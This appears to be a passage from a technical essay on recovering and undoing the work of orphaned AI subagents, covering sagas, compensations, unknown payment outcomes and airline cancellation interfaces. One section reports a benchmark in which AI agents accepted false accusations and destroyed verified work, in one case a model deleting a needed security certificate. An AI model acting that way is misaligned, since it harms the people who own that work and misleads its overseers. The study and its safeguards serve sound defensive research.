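If the payment provider has no status query, ignores idempotency keys, sends no lasting confirmation and can't check for a charge before refunding it, the recovery manager can't tell whether the card was charged. The provider may have charged it and sent a reply that never arrived, or the request may never have reached the provider.

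Since the manager has the same information in both cases, any fixed rule leads to the same action in both. Paying again fails in the first case, while assuming success or refunding the fee fails in the second. Calling off the trip without a refund also fails in the first case, because the conference keeps the €300. Choosing at random can still produce the wrong action. A more capable model doesn't help either, because nothing it can read shows which case occurred.

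Trofimov and Novikov conclude that no protocol can close the job in this situation and guarantee avoiding all these errors. The manager can wait, but then the job stays open. They derive this limit from their definitions and leave a formal proof for later. They relate it to the classical database problem of making an action happen exactly once over an unreliable connection. Zhu and Wang reach a similar limit for quiescence. Two services can look identical from outside while only one still has a late effect to come. If a service provides no query, fence, enforced expiry or final receipt, and nobody can observe the effect independently, the verdict has to remain "indeterminate".

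A person may still be able to find out outside the tool whether the payment went through. An operator can call the conference office, or the traveller can check the card statement. A charge on the statement confirms the payment, but the absence of one is weaker evidence because a card payment may take days to appear. Until there is an answer, the log entry should remain "unknown" and the €300 should remain quarantined.

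## Choosing whether to undo, finish or wait

Suppose that by 14:20 the recovery manager has stopped the orphan and confirmed the flight and the hotel with their providers. The conference payment may still be open. The manager can cancel the bookings, finish booking the trip, or leave everything in place until the traveller answers.

### Five questions, in order

1. *Has the pivot committed?* If so, Microsoft advises completing all the remaining steps. The conference trip has no pivot, so it can go either way.
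2. *Does the manager know the remaining steps, and may it still carry them out?* The log lists the fee and the email, but the recovery grant covers neither. Finishing therefore needs the traveller's approval.
3. *Does the principal still want the result?* The log may hold a condition that the manager can check, such as "only if my colleague is going". In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that permits an action under a condition also permits its compensation if the condition later becomes false. Under such a policy, the colleague's withdrawal would be enough to justify cancelling.
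4. *What does each option cost?* This includes the cost of having guessed wrong about what the principal wants.
5. *When does the cheapest option expire?* For the flight this is 18:00, which limits how long the manager can wait.

The first two questions rule out options, and costs matter only when comparing the rest. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* describes a controller that works similarly. It rejects any action that would add a violation in even one state compatible with the evidence, however unlikely, and uses probabilities only to choose among the remaining actions. It would therefore reject paying the conference again under a new key, even if the first payment had probably failed.

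Undoing the work may still make sense after a pivot. If the hotel were non-refundable, booking it would be a pivot, and a manager that followed the rule strictly would go on to pay the fee and email the host. That makes little sense if the traveller has lost interest, because cancelling the flight before 18:00 would still recover €420. A manager that is unsure of the answer to the third question should ask before it completes anything.

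The decision doesn't seem to need elaborate planning. The same study compared a planner that looked up to six decisions ahead with three simpler policies on 37 simulated failures, and each of the four safely completed 28. The planner saved a little in simulated fees but needed more computation. All four had a list of the possible outcomes, which a real recovery manager rarely has.

Advice helped two open-weight models, which completed 9 of 58 cases with only the evidence and 30 when they also received the planner's recommended next action. The researchers didn't test whether advice from a simple rule would have helped as much. Still, it seems sensible to put the five questions into ordinary code and give the model the answer.

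### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose the traveller is in a meeting until 19:00, and let p be the probability that they still want the trip. Cancelling both bookings before 18:00 costs €60 for the hotel. If the traveller did want the trip, we assume that rebooking it costs an extra €250. The expected cost of undoing is therefore 60 + 250p euros.

Keeping the bookings until the traveller answers costs nothing if they want the trip and €180 if they don't, so the expected cost is 180(1 − p). The conference fee is fully refundable in both cases and drops out. The two options cost the same when

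60 + 250p = 180(1 − p), so p = 120/430 ≈ 0.28.

| Chance that the traveller still wants the trip | Cancel both before 18:00 | Keep both until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €85 | €162 |
| 28% | €130 | €130 |
| 50% | €185 | €90 |
| 90% | €285 | €18 |

The manager only needs to judge whether p is above or below 0.28. A crash is no evidence that the traveller has changed their mind, so keeping the bookings is a reasonable default after one. A deliberate stop may be such evidence, so the same default may not apply. AWS's *Saga patterns* makes a related distinction for ordinary software between infrastructure failures, which call for a retry, and business failures such as an invalid payment, which call for compensation.

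Other prices move the threshold. Let h be the fee for cancelling at any time, d the increase at the deadline, and r the extra cost of rebooking. The threshold is then

p = d / (h + d + r).

If the flight stayed free to cancel until 20:00, the traveller's answer at 19:00 would arrive in time, so the increase d would be zero and waiting would be at least as cheap as cancelling for every value of p. If the hotel were non-refundable, h would be €600 and the threshold would fall to 120/970, or about 0.12, because cancelling early would still save only €120 while a mistake would waste a €600 room.

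The manager can also cancel the flight now and decide about the hotel later. The hotel charges €60 whether the cancellation comes before or after 18:00, so only the flight is urgent. If €150 of the €250 is the higher fare for a new flight, cancelling the flight alone costs 60(1 − p) + 150p. At p = 0.28 that is €85 instead of €130. Cancelling only the flight is cheaper than cancelling both bookings whenever the traveller might still want the trip, and cheaper than keeping both until p reaches about 0.44.

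Some systems would not allow this. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a transaction system for AI-generated workflows, rejects a compensation that would leave a record in force when something it depends on is not in force. In the log for trip-88, the hotel's arrival date depends on the flight. That dependency is weak, because a replacement flight could arrive on the same day, but the log would have to show that it is weak.

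If the traveller turned out not to want the trip, finishing the arrangements at once would cost about as much as keeping the bookings, and it would also send an email that nobody can take back. The main advantage of finishing is a secure place at the conference, which matters only if the conference might fill up. The calculation also leaves out anything without a price, such as the talk the traveller might miss if the flights sold out.

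Asking the traveller before 18:00 has almost no downside. If they reply in time, the expected cost falls to 60(1 − p), the lowest of any option. The manager should therefore ask immediately and put off any cancellation until shortly before the deadline, leaving enough time to check that it worked.

### What to do if nobody answers

Database designers have faced the same choice. SQL Server sometimes restarts with transactions whose outcome the coordinator can't establish. An administrator can set it to presume that they committed, presume that they aborted, or presume nothing, according to Microsoft's *in-doubt xact resolution (server configuration option)*. Either presumption can shorten the outage. By default SQL Server presumes nothing, so recovery fails and the administrator finds out that something is wrong.

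Undoing by default requires the least understanding of the plan, because the recovery manager needs only the compensations in the log. The traveller ends up roughly where they started, minus some fees, and the abandoned work stops occupying rooms and seats. Similarly, Microsoft's *Transaction State Resolution After a System Failure* explains that a timeout aborts unfinished database transactions, after 60 seconds by default, because faulty programs could otherwise hold resources indefinitely.

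Some agent systems undo unfinished work by running compensating actions. *SagaLLM* (2025), a framework for planning with several agents, does this when an operation fails. It stores the inputs, outputs and reasoning behind each step so that it can compensate even if the original agents are unavailable. After a crash, *Mnemosyne* finds the last clean restore point and compensates the groups of steps committed since then.

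A program can usually rerun an aborted database transaction, but an agent that cancels a seat may lose it to someone else. Stopping can also do damage that no compensating action can repair. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, so a security monitor ends the job, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or accepted the loss of privacy to save the money.

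They also suspect that developers would let agents guess more often if undoing their work were easy and reliable. To counter this, they propose counting every rollback against the reputation of the agent that caused it. They haven't measured the effect, and researchers still dispute the similar claim that drivers take more risks when they wear seatbelts.

Finishing by default preserves the work already done for the principal. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends retrying the failed step first, then trying a substitute, and compensating only as a last resort. In its travel example, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the customer should decide whether to cancel.

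Anthropic gives a related reason in its guidance for its Claude models. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through, because incomplete actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting. The passage is about an agent that doubts its own task, but a half-booked trip can also do more harm than a fully booked one or none at all. Anthropic also asks Claude to comply with its genuine requests to stop, so the comparison doesn't justify ignoring a stop command.

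The best objection to finishing the work is that it creates new effects for someone who may no longer want them. An unwanted booking can be cancelled for a fee, but by then the host may have read the email and arranged a meeting. Resuming after a restart can also duplicate irreversible actions, as *Always-On Agents* notes.

The third default is to leave everything in place and ask. Two-phase commit offers a precedent, since a participating database may have voted to commit but not yet received the coordinator's decision. Under Teradata's *In-Doubt Resolution*, such a participant must wait rather than commit or roll back on its own. For the trip, the argument for asking is that only the traveller knows whether p is 0 or 1. Microsoft also recommends pausing for a person when a case is ambiguous or has a high impact. Bhatia and Neuman argue that when a loss is irreversible, the system should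 offer the user a choice between losses, with a short summary of what is complete, undone, pending and irreversible.

But if the manager waits for an answer and the traveller is asleep or offline at 18:00, the manager has in effect chosen to keep the flight. Frequent questions also train people to approve requests without reading them, a problem known as warning fatigue.

The manager can avoid most of these problems by asking the traveller a question with a deadline and a stated default. At 14:20, it could write: "Your trip is half booked. Cancelling costs €60 before 18:00 and €180 afterwards. If you don't reply by 17:45, we will keep both bookings." Ideally, the traveller would choose that default before the first booking, when nobody is in a hurry. After a crash, with no sign that the plans have changed, keeping the bookings looks like the right default for this trip. Cancelling would be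 the right default for a job where rebooking is cheap and the late cancellation fee is high.

### Letting a model decide that a saga has failed

The recovery manager also has to judge whether anything went wrong. If a language model makes that judgement, a complaint alone may lead it to undo good work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with CAVE-Bench, which has 365 tasks in six domains. In some tasks the agent inherited correct work and saved evidence for it, as after a handover. In others it first did the work itself and verified it. The agent then faced a false accusation that the work had caused a later problem, with no fix named.

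The workspace contained evidence supporting the existing work, but the facts that would have refuted the accusation were in outside systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The researchers call accepting the accusation "gaslight sycophancy" and damaging correct work as a result "destructive over-correction". They measured damage by running a fixed series of later events, such as web connections or payments, on what the agent left behind.

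They ran 14 models in Claude Code. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Runs in which it accepted the accusation | Runs in which it damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

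Several models damaged the work more often than they accepted the blame. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the change, while the stronger ones often cited the evidence for keeping the work and changed it anyway. Claude Opus 5 did this in more than half of the runs where it damaged the work. In one task, a manager blamed a correct security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that the site needed the certificate for encrypted connections, then removed it.

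Average damage differed by only about one point on a 100-point scale between work inherited with saved evidence and work the agent had just finished. Delegation mattered more, with average damage of 36 points when the task had the agent pass the operation to a subagent, compared with 12 when the agent continued a long session.

For the conference trip, a message such as "the hotel booking is causing problems, please sort it out" should not be enough to start a cancellation. The manager should require a provider's record of the failure or a decision from the traveller. Mao and colleagues tested similar safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, which damaged the work in 41.9% of runs without them. An instruction to demand new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed a second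 time, reduced it to 11.9%. Applying this block only when the recent transcript showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence reduced it to 10.8%.

These rates don't carry over directly to orphaned work. Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that never undid anything would have had a perfect score, and a safeguard that also blocked necessary repairs would not have been penalized. A half-booked trip, however, is unfinished, and some of it may need undoing. A recovery manager can also usually ask the airline whether a booking exists, and its log contains a specific compensation with a known fee, whereas the agents in the benchmark had to invent their own remedy. The closest match is the conference payment if the provider offers no way to look it up, because a model that reads "the payment failed" then can't check the claim.

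## Running the compensations and closing the case

Suppose the traveller replies at 14:30 that the colleague has dropped out, and asks the recovery manager to cancel everything. The manager already owns trip-88, has stopped the orphaned subagent and may spend up to €100 on fees. It still has to run the compensations in a sensible order and make sure that it does no new damage if it crashes.

### The algorithm in eight steps

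The manager keeps all its progress in the saga log, so that another program can continue from any point:

1. *Claim the saga.* The manager makes itself the sole owner with one atomic write, and checks before every request that it still is.
2. *Rebuild the dependency graph.* From the log, it links each step to the steps it depends on. Steps with unknown outcomes belong in the graph too, because they may have had an effect.
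3. *Choose a step that no remaining step depends on.* The hotel's dates depend on the flight, so the hotel goes before the flight. The conference fee can go at any time.
4. *Write down the intent.* The entry holds the exact request, the highest acceptable fee and an idempotency key for the compensation, such as trip-88-C2.
5. *Send the request.* If no reply comes, the manager repeats it with the same key, waiting longer each time.
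6. *Record the result.* The provider's reference and the fee go into the log in a single write.
7. *Escalate what the manager can't undo.* If there is no compensation, the provider refuses for good or the fee is over the limit, a person takes over the item. The manager leaves in place whatever that item strictly depends on, and carries on with unrelated steps.
8. *Repeat from step 3* until every step has a result or a person responsible for it, then write the closing report.

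The compensation needs its own key. If the manager reused trip-88-T2, the key of the original booking, the hotel might return the old booking confirmation without canceling anything.

Runtimes run compensations in different orders. Atomix follows the dependencies, as in step 3. Microsoft's *Saga Orchestration*, a tutorial for its agent runtime, undoes the most recent step first. That is safe as long as steps depend only on earlier ones, but at 17:55 it could delay the free cancellation of the flight until a slow conference refund finishes.

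*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, Colombo and Pace's survey of compensation theories, found no order for running compensations that designers generally prefer. Some theories run them all in parallel, some run them strictly in reverse, some mirror the original work, and some leave the choice to the programmer. In the survey's bookshop example, the compensations mirror the original work. The shop takes books out of stock, packs them while charging the customer, and then books a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop unpacks the books and refunds the customer in parallel, then raises the stock count.

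If the unpacking fails, raising the count makes no sense, because the books are still in a parcel. Under step 7, the manager would leave the count unchanged but still refund the customer. The routine in Microsoft's tutorial goes through every completed step and collects those whose compensation failed, so it would apparently raise the count anyway.

That routine also has no state for an unknown outcome, which matters for orphaned work. It marks a step that times out as failed, and it compensates only steps marked as committed. If the conference payment went through but the reply never came, the routine would not refund it.

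The graph may contain mistakes. *TRW* (2026), which sets out a consistency contract for the world models that systems act on, treats missing and superfluous links differently. A missing link removes any guarantee that the repair is complete, while a superfluous one only makes the repair larger than necessary. If the traveller cancelled just the flight and the log didn't link it to an airport transfer, the driver would still go to the airport to meet them. With a superfluous link, the worst result is an unnecessary cancellation, so an agent unsure whether one booking depends on another should record the link.

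### A crash after the hotel cancellation

Suppose the first recovery manager, R1, crashes partway through. A second one, R2, finds the saga at a later scan:

| Time | Event | What the log shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 14:31 | R1 withdraws the unsent email | T4 withdrawn |
| 14:32 | R1 writes the intent to cancel the hotel, then sends the request | C2 sent under key trip-88-C2 |
| 14:33 | The hotel cancels the room and charges €60; R1 crashes before storing the reply | C2 sent, no result |
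| 14:50 | R2 finds that R1's claim has expired and takes over | Owner: R2 |
| 14:51 | R2 repeats the request with the same key; the hotel returns its first confirmation | C2 confirmed, €60 |
| 14:52 | R2 cancels flight K7Q2MX | C1 confirmed, no fee |
| 14:53 | R2 sends the conditional refund for trip-88-T3; the provider finds the charge and accepts the refund | C3 accepted, €300 due back |

At 14:50, the outcome of the hotel cancellation is unknown, as the outcome of the conference payment was at 14:00. R2 can repeat the request because R1 logged it with its key before sending it and the recovery grant covers cancellations.

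If the hotel ignores keys, its reply to the second request might be "no such booking". A simple program could take this for a failure and call a person. R2 should check the booking's status before calling a person, because the room may already be cancelled, which is the intended result.

The written intent matters more when the compensation pays out money. Suppose R1 had refunded the fee by an ordinary transfer of €300 and crashed before logging it. R2 would find no record of the transfer and might send another €300. R1 should also set aside the hotel's €60 from the recovery grant when it writes the intent, so that R2 counts the fee once and doesn't spend the same €60 on something else.

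### Subagents with subagents of their own

The booking subagent may have delegated too. Suppose it gave the hotel to its own subagent, which ran a small saga to book the room, reserve a parking space, and order an airport transfer. Trofimov and Novikov note that a workflow at one level can serve as a single operation at the level above. The log of trip-88 could therefore list the whole stay as one step, T2, with a link to the three-step child saga.

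If the child saga finished, one compensation may be enough, such as cancelling the whole stay. If it stopped halfway, the manager has to stop its agent and run the eight steps on the child's own log before marking T2 as undone. Colombo and Pace describe a payment made up of several transfers between accounts. Each transfer needs its own reversal in case the payment fails midway, but a single compensation can reverse the whole payment once it is complete.

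The theories in their survey differ on what to do with the small compensations once the child saga has finished. Some discard them, some pass them up to the parent, and some pass them up only if the designer has supplied no larger replacement. For orphaned work, keeping them until the whole trip closes seems safest. If a different company runs the car park, cancelling the stay may release the room but not the parking space, and the manager then needs the separate instruction for cancelling the parking.

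The manager can't always look inside a child saga. An agent books a flight with one call, but the airline may handle it as a long workflow with the payment company and the airport. If a timeout occurs in that workflow, the agent sees only an unknown outcome, as Trofimov and Novikov point out. The manager can then only compensate the booking as a whole and rely on the airline to clean up its own part.

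A compensation can also have several steps, such as a refund followed by an email explaining it. Some theories therefore allow compensations to have compensations, although Colombo and Pace found that real examples rarely, if ever, need them. For example, if the hotel has cancelled the room and the airline's website is down, booking the room again would only add to the cost. The manager should keep trying the airline and then escalate.

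### When others have acted in between

While the trip was half booked, other guests booked rooms and the conference registered more visitors. The compensations can't return the hotel and conference systems to their earlier state without destroying those bookings and registrations, so restoring that state is the wrong test of success.

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) sought a way to undo a transaction after other transactions had used its results, without aborting those too. Their model covers a range of correct compensations, from the ordinary database undo to special-purpose ones written for a particular application.

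Colombo and Pace restate their definition of soundness as a comparison between two histories. In one, a transaction T runs, a compensation C later undoes it, and other transactions use data that T changed. In the other, T never runs. The compensation is sound if the outcome for those other transactions is the same in both.

Even and Spelt, in *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, explain the conditions that make this possible. If C follows T immediately, the two together must change nothing. If some other work U came in between, it must be possible to move U ahead of T without changing the result. For this purpose T and U commute, and C works as if it had followed T directly:

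T, U, C = U, T, C = U

Take a shop's stock count. T reserves three items, U sells two items to another customer, and C puts the three reserved items back. The last column shows what happens if the shop instead restores a snapshot, a copy of the count saved before T:

| Stock at the start | T never happens | T, U, then C adds three | T, U, then restore the old count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 → 8 | 10 → 7 → 5 → 8 | 10 → 7 → 5 → 10 |
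| 4 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 1 → sale refused → 4 | 4 → 1 → sale refused → 4 |

If the shop started with ten items in stock, the compensation correctly leaves the count at eight. Restoring the snapshot sets it back to ten, which erases the other customer's purchase, so the shop may later sell two items it doesn't have.

With four items, even the compensation isn't sound, because putting the items back doesn't undo the shop's earlier refusal of a customer. The two operations commute only when stock is plentiful. Trofimov and Novikov note that commutativity often depends on the state, so a designer can't assume that two tools that are safe to combine in one state are safe to combine in every state.

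The obvious reverse operation can also be wrong. For example, an agent mistakenly pays €100 into an account holding €500, and the bank then adds 2% interest, bringing the balance to €612. Taking back €100 leaves €512, but without the mistake the account would hold €510. The correct compensation takes back €102, so whoever writes it has to know how the bank pays interest.

The log has to record whether each step changed anything. Even and Spelt describe an editing program that adds a link to a set. If the link was already there, adding it has no effect, but an undo that removes it would delete someone's earlier work. Their add operation therefore returns whether it added the link, and the undo removes the link only if it did. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify such pairs of operations and undos. Similarly, if the booking subagent signs the traveller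 up for a conference newsletter, the compensation should cancel the subscription only if the traveller didn't already have one.

Agents that edit files or databases often have snapshots, and restoring one is simple and requires no understanding of the individual changes. This is safe if nobody else could have written to the same place since the snapshot was taken. But if the agent and the traveller share an itinerary, and the traveller has added a dinner since the agent's last edit, restoring the snapshot deletes the dinner. Removing only the lines the agent added keeps the dinner.

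The hotel booking fails the strict test anyway, since booking and then cancelling a room costs €60. Colombo and Pace write that perfect compensations are rare in practice and that theorists assume them mainly to check that compensations run in the right order. One later theory requires only that the final state be equivalent to the original by a standard the designer chooses. For the trip, the designer could require that no bookings remain active and that fees total no more than €100.

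### Five kinds of damage that can remain

Trofimov and Novikov define eight anomalies, patterns of effects that a safe workflow should avoid. A1 to A3 come from acting on an unknown outcome, but A4 to A8 can occur even if every provider replies promptly.

*Uncompensated residue* (A4) is an effect that survives after the agent has abandoned the job, because no compensation exists, none was run, or the one that ran only partly undid the effect. The standard example is a non-refundable ticket. A parking space that the agent booked but never logged is also residue. A compensation exists for the booking, but the manager doesn't run it because the booking isn't in the log.

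An employer's agent might send a job offer before the responsible manager has approved it, and then have to withdraw it if the approval never comes. Sending it early is *premature externalization* (A5), and whether that counts as an error depends on what the system guarantees. It is allowed in a saga designed to act early and compensate later, but a system that guarantees nothing provisional will be released has to hold the offer until the manager approves it. The flight and hotel for the conference trip were also booked early in this sense, and the designer accepted the risk because both could be cancelled.

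*Contaminated speculation* (A6) occurs when work that is kept depends on work that is undone. Suppose one agent reserves a meeting room and another sends invitations naming it. If the orchestrator then drops the first agent's plan and releases the room, the invitations name a room that is no longer reserved. This resembles a dirty read in a database, where one transaction reads data that another later rolls back. Even if the agent can withdraw the invitations, some guests may already be on their way. If the log links the invitations to the room, the manager can send a correction before it releases the room. Waiting to send the invitations until the reservation is final avoids the problem.

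The dependency graph doesn't help with *conflicting externalization* (A7), because neither side has used the other's work. For example, if two coding agents start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible changes, the result may depend on which one published last. If the file has a version history, someone can roll back one change and reapply it on top of the other. If the changes are irreversible and don't commute, there is no general way to repair the result, so they have to be ordered before they are published. Recovery can cause the same problem, for example when the manager restores a configuration file that another agent is updating.

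The last anomaly, *phantom compensation* (A8), involves people or systems outside the saga. An agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the agent withdraws the offer. The withdrawal works but doesn't undo what the supplier did. If the email to the host had gone out before the crash, the host might have moved a meeting or reserved a table. The manager could apologise, but it would have no command to return the meeting to its original time. The only dependable protection is to control when outsiders see an effect. Trofimov and Novikov compared six recent agent systems with their list and found that none controls outside reactions and none covers all eight anomalies.

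### Why two irreversible effects can't leave together

Suppose a company's agent has to submit a bid for a contract and pay a non-refundable deposit, and each is useless without the other. An outbox can hold both until the company approves, but must then release them one at a time.

If the agent pays first, the portal may crash or reject the bid for good, and the agent then has no correct way to finish. Declaring the job done would leave out a required effect (A2), and abandoning it would leave the deposit paid (A4). If the agent submits the bid first, the bank may refuse the payment, leaving the company with a binding bid and no deposit. A better orchestrator, a larger log or a faster recovery manager doesn't help, because there is always a moment when only one of the two effects has happened.

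Ruling this out requires the tools to commit jointly, as Trofimov and Novikov note, but a guarantee from even one tool would help here. If the portal guaranteed to accept the bid until 17:00, the agent could pay the deposit and then submit the bid, retrying if necessary. The payment would be the pivot and the bid a retriable step. But a crash that lasted beyond 17:00 could still leave the deposit paid and the bid unsubmitted.

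### The closing report

When the compensations have run, someone has to be able to see what is left without reading the whole log. Mohammadi and colleagues give each effect in an aborted job a label, and report everything that isn't clean to an operator. Their labels can serve as the basis of the closing report:

- *Clean:* the compensation succeeded, or the effect never left the outbox.
- *Unresolved:* the compensation failed or doesn't exist, or it left a cost behind.
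- *Leaked:* an irreversible effect went out before the decision to abandon the job, such as an email that had already reached the host.
- *Partly committed:* the runtime released one of several irreversible effects, and a later one failed after all its retries, as with the deposit and the bid.

This list has no separate label for an unknown outcome. The closing report should count such an outcome as unresolved and show the largest amount that could still be at stake.

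For trip-88, the report at 14:55 might look like this:

| Item | Outcome | Remaining cost | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight K7Q2MX | Clean, cancelled at 14:52 | None | Recovery manager R2, nothing left to do |
| Hotel | Unresolved, cancelled with a fee | €60 | The traveller, who can pay or ask for a waiver |
| Conference fee | Unresolved until the refund arrives | €300 outstanding | The operator, who checks the card account in a week |
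| Email to the host | Clean, never sent | None | Recovery manager R2, nothing left to do |

"Unresolved" seems too strong for the hotel, where everything went as planned and the fee was known in advance. The label would also be less useful as a warning if it applied to every cancellation with a fee. The report should separate costs the principal has accepted from problems that still need work. In this case, only the refund needs watching.

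A single status for the whole saga hides these differences. In Microsoft's runtime, "completed" covers both a saga whose steps all succeeded and one whose compensations all succeeded. A traveller who saw that trip-88 was "completed" might assume the trip was booked even if its bookings had been cancelled. If a compensation fails, the saga becomes "escalated", and the tutorial advises developers to set up an alert for this. The saga can't leave that state, even after a person fixes the problem, so the follow-up needs its own record.

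The designer can also decide in advance which endings are acceptable. Colombo and Pace describe a method that tags each action with how it ended, for example as successful, aborted, compensated or half-compensated, and compares the result with a list of permitted combinations. For the trip, the list might include one combination with everything booked and another with everything cancelled and no email sent. It would not include a cancelled flight with a hotel room still booked, so the manager would have to pass that case to a person even if no individual request had failed.

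The manager can give up its claim once every open item has a named person who has accepted it. The log should keep the payment's key and reference until the refund arrives, because the operator will need them if the conference disputes the refund.

### Paying for what remains

The report may show that the traveller has lost €60 because of someone else's crash. Compensation in the ordinary sense then becomes relevant. Gray (1981) wrote that people adjust bad transactions through further compensating transactions, "including legal redress", but a lawsuit over a hotel fee would cost far more than the fee.

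*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a cheaper arrangement called Recourse. The company operating the agent deposits money before the agent acts. If an action goes wrong and recovery doesn't repair everything, the affected customer receives money from the deposit. The deposit sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds according to fixed rules, so neither side can hold it back.

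The two sides settle the terms in advance: which action and which resources the contract covers, how to attempt recovery, which losses count, what evidence is necessary, how to calculate the payment, and the deadlines. The deposit must cover the highest possible payment on top of all other open claims. In the researchers' example, an agent deletes too many rows from a database:

1. The agent's software issues a signed receipt for the deletion.
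2. The recovery program restores the rows from a snapshot and issues a receipt for the result, including the rows still missing and the length of the outage.
3. The contract calculates the payment from these figures, up to the agreed limit.
4. Anyone may dispute the claim during a set period. If nobody does, the customer gets the money.

Recovery always comes first, so the payment covers only what recovery could not repair. As described earlier, restoring the snapshot in this example may erase rows that other people have changed. Recourse requires the contract to cover side effects of recovery too, so the terms would have to count any erased rows as part of the loss.

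The automatic route requires evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's word, such as a receipt signed by the database provider or a result that anyone can reproduce. If only the operator has signed, the claim goes to an arbitrator. The automatic route also relies on somebody checking the claims. A person who files a claim stakes an amount b, and a challenger stakes γb. If checking costs c and the claim is false with probability p, challenging it pays off on average when

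pb − (1 − p)γb − c > 0, so p > (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

If each side stakes €50 and checking costs €5, a challenger needs to be more than 55% sure that the claim is false. If checking costs €25, the threshold rises to 75%. Small claims are therefore the least likely to attract a challenger, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that low-value cases remain exposed until someone pays people to watch them.

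In a simulated test with a database, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local recovery alone. An ordinary escrow account with the same payment rule did exactly as well. The benefit therefore came from the deposit and the agreed rule, and the blockchain matters only if the parties don't trust anyone to hold the money. For a travel agency and its customers, a written guarantee to refund cancellation fees up to €100 would probably be enough.

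Recourse excludes losses that nobody can limit or measure beforehand: stolen or published data, irreversible transfers, damaged reputations, effects in the physical world, and consequences that spread without limit. The researchers instead recommend strict approval before any action that could cause such losses. The hotel's €60 fee could qualify for recourse because it is known in advance and the hotel can sign a receipt for it, but the host's rearranged afternoon could not.

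## How bookings, payments and deployments are undone

The €60 hotel fee and the 18:00 flight deadline are invented, but real providers publish similar terms, and an agent can read most of them before it commits. These terms determine what it costs to undo an orphaned subagent's work and what happens to that work if nobody returns to it.

### A flight, from hold to refund

Duffel gives software a single interface for booking with many airlines. On some flights, a customer can reserve a seat now and pay later, which Duffel calls a hold order. Duffel's *Holding Orders and Paying Later* describes the calls an agent would make:

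1. *Search.* Each offer shows whether the airline wants payment at once. If it doesn't, the offer gives a payment deadline and sometimes a time until which the airline guarantees the price.
2. *Hold.* The agent creates an order of the type "hold" and leaves out the payment details.
3. *Check the price.* The agent retrieves the order again, because the fare may have changed.
4. *Pay.* The agent sends the order number and the current price. Duffel rejects the payment if that price is out of date, or if the airline has changed the flight in the meantime.

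The price guarantee can end long before the payment deadline. In one of Duffel's examples, it ends on 1 June and payment is due by 20 June. A recovery manager that finds the order on 10 June can still buy the seat, but the fare may be higher. The flight times may also have changed without notice, since Duffel doesn't report changes to a held order until someone has paid for it.

If nobody pays for a hold order by the deadline, the airline releases the seat. A hold order therefore works like the reservation in Try-Confirm/Cancel and leaves no ticket to cancel after a crash. But the airline also releases the seat if the traveller still wants it, and a successor agent then has to place a new order at the current fare.

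Duffel's field for whether an order is awaiting payment is "false" both after the customer has paid and after an unpaid hold has expired. A successor that checks only this field could report an expired hold as a paid ticket. Duffel's *We now include data on when an Order was paid for* introduced a separate payment time to distinguish the two cases.

Paying for a hold can also have an unknown outcome. According to Duffel's *Payments*, the airline may have recorded the payment even if the request returns an internal server error, and the customer should contact Duffel's support team before trying again. Before calling a person, a recovery manager can check Duffel's record of the order, which is a copy of the airline's and shows when Duffel last compared the two. Duffel's *Orders* treats a copy less than a minute old as up to date.

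The manager can also search Duffel for an order whose confirmation never arrived, using the number of the offer that the agent accepted. The agent knows that number before it books, so the number belongs in the intent that the agent writes to the saga log. The agent can attach its own label to an order, such as trip-88-T1, but Duffel doesn't offer a search by label.

Cancelling a booking takes two calls, as Duffel's *Cancelling an Order* explains. The agent first asks for a quote, which states the refund amount, where the refund will go and when the quote expires. The booking stays in place until the agent confirms the quote in a second call. Duffel accepts only the most recent quote, so if two programs ask for one, the earlier program's confirmation fails. Virgin Atlantic's *Voluntary Cancellation Flow* describes the same two stages in the airline's own interface.

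The refund quote is useful to a recovery manager with a spending limit. Suppose the manager requests a quote at 18:05 and the airline offers €300 back on the €420 ticket. Cancelling would lose €120, which is above the manager's €100 limit, so it can ask the traveller to decide before cancelling anything.

The manager should also check what form the refund takes and where it goes. Some airlines give credit towards future flights instead of money. The credit is usually tied to one passenger, and €420 of it may be worth little to someone who rarely flies with that airline. A recovery grant should state whether credit counts as a refund. If the company that runs the agents paid from its own balance with Duffel, a refund to the original form of payment goes back to that balance, and the company still has to repay the traveller.

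Many tickets can be cancelled for a full refund during a "void window", which typically ends 24 hours after payment. Duffel reports when the window ends for each eligible order. Orders placed within about a week of departure may not have a void window.

US law has a similar rule. The version of eCFR's *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan* in force in July 2026 applies to reservations made at least a week before departure. For at least 24 hours, an airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment or let the customer cancel without penalty. The airline chooses which, so an agent can't assume that it can cancel a paid ticket without penalty. The conference trip's airline offers less than the second option, which would have let the traveller cancel until 13:41 the next day.

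| State of the flight | How to undo it | Cost and deadline | If nobody acts |
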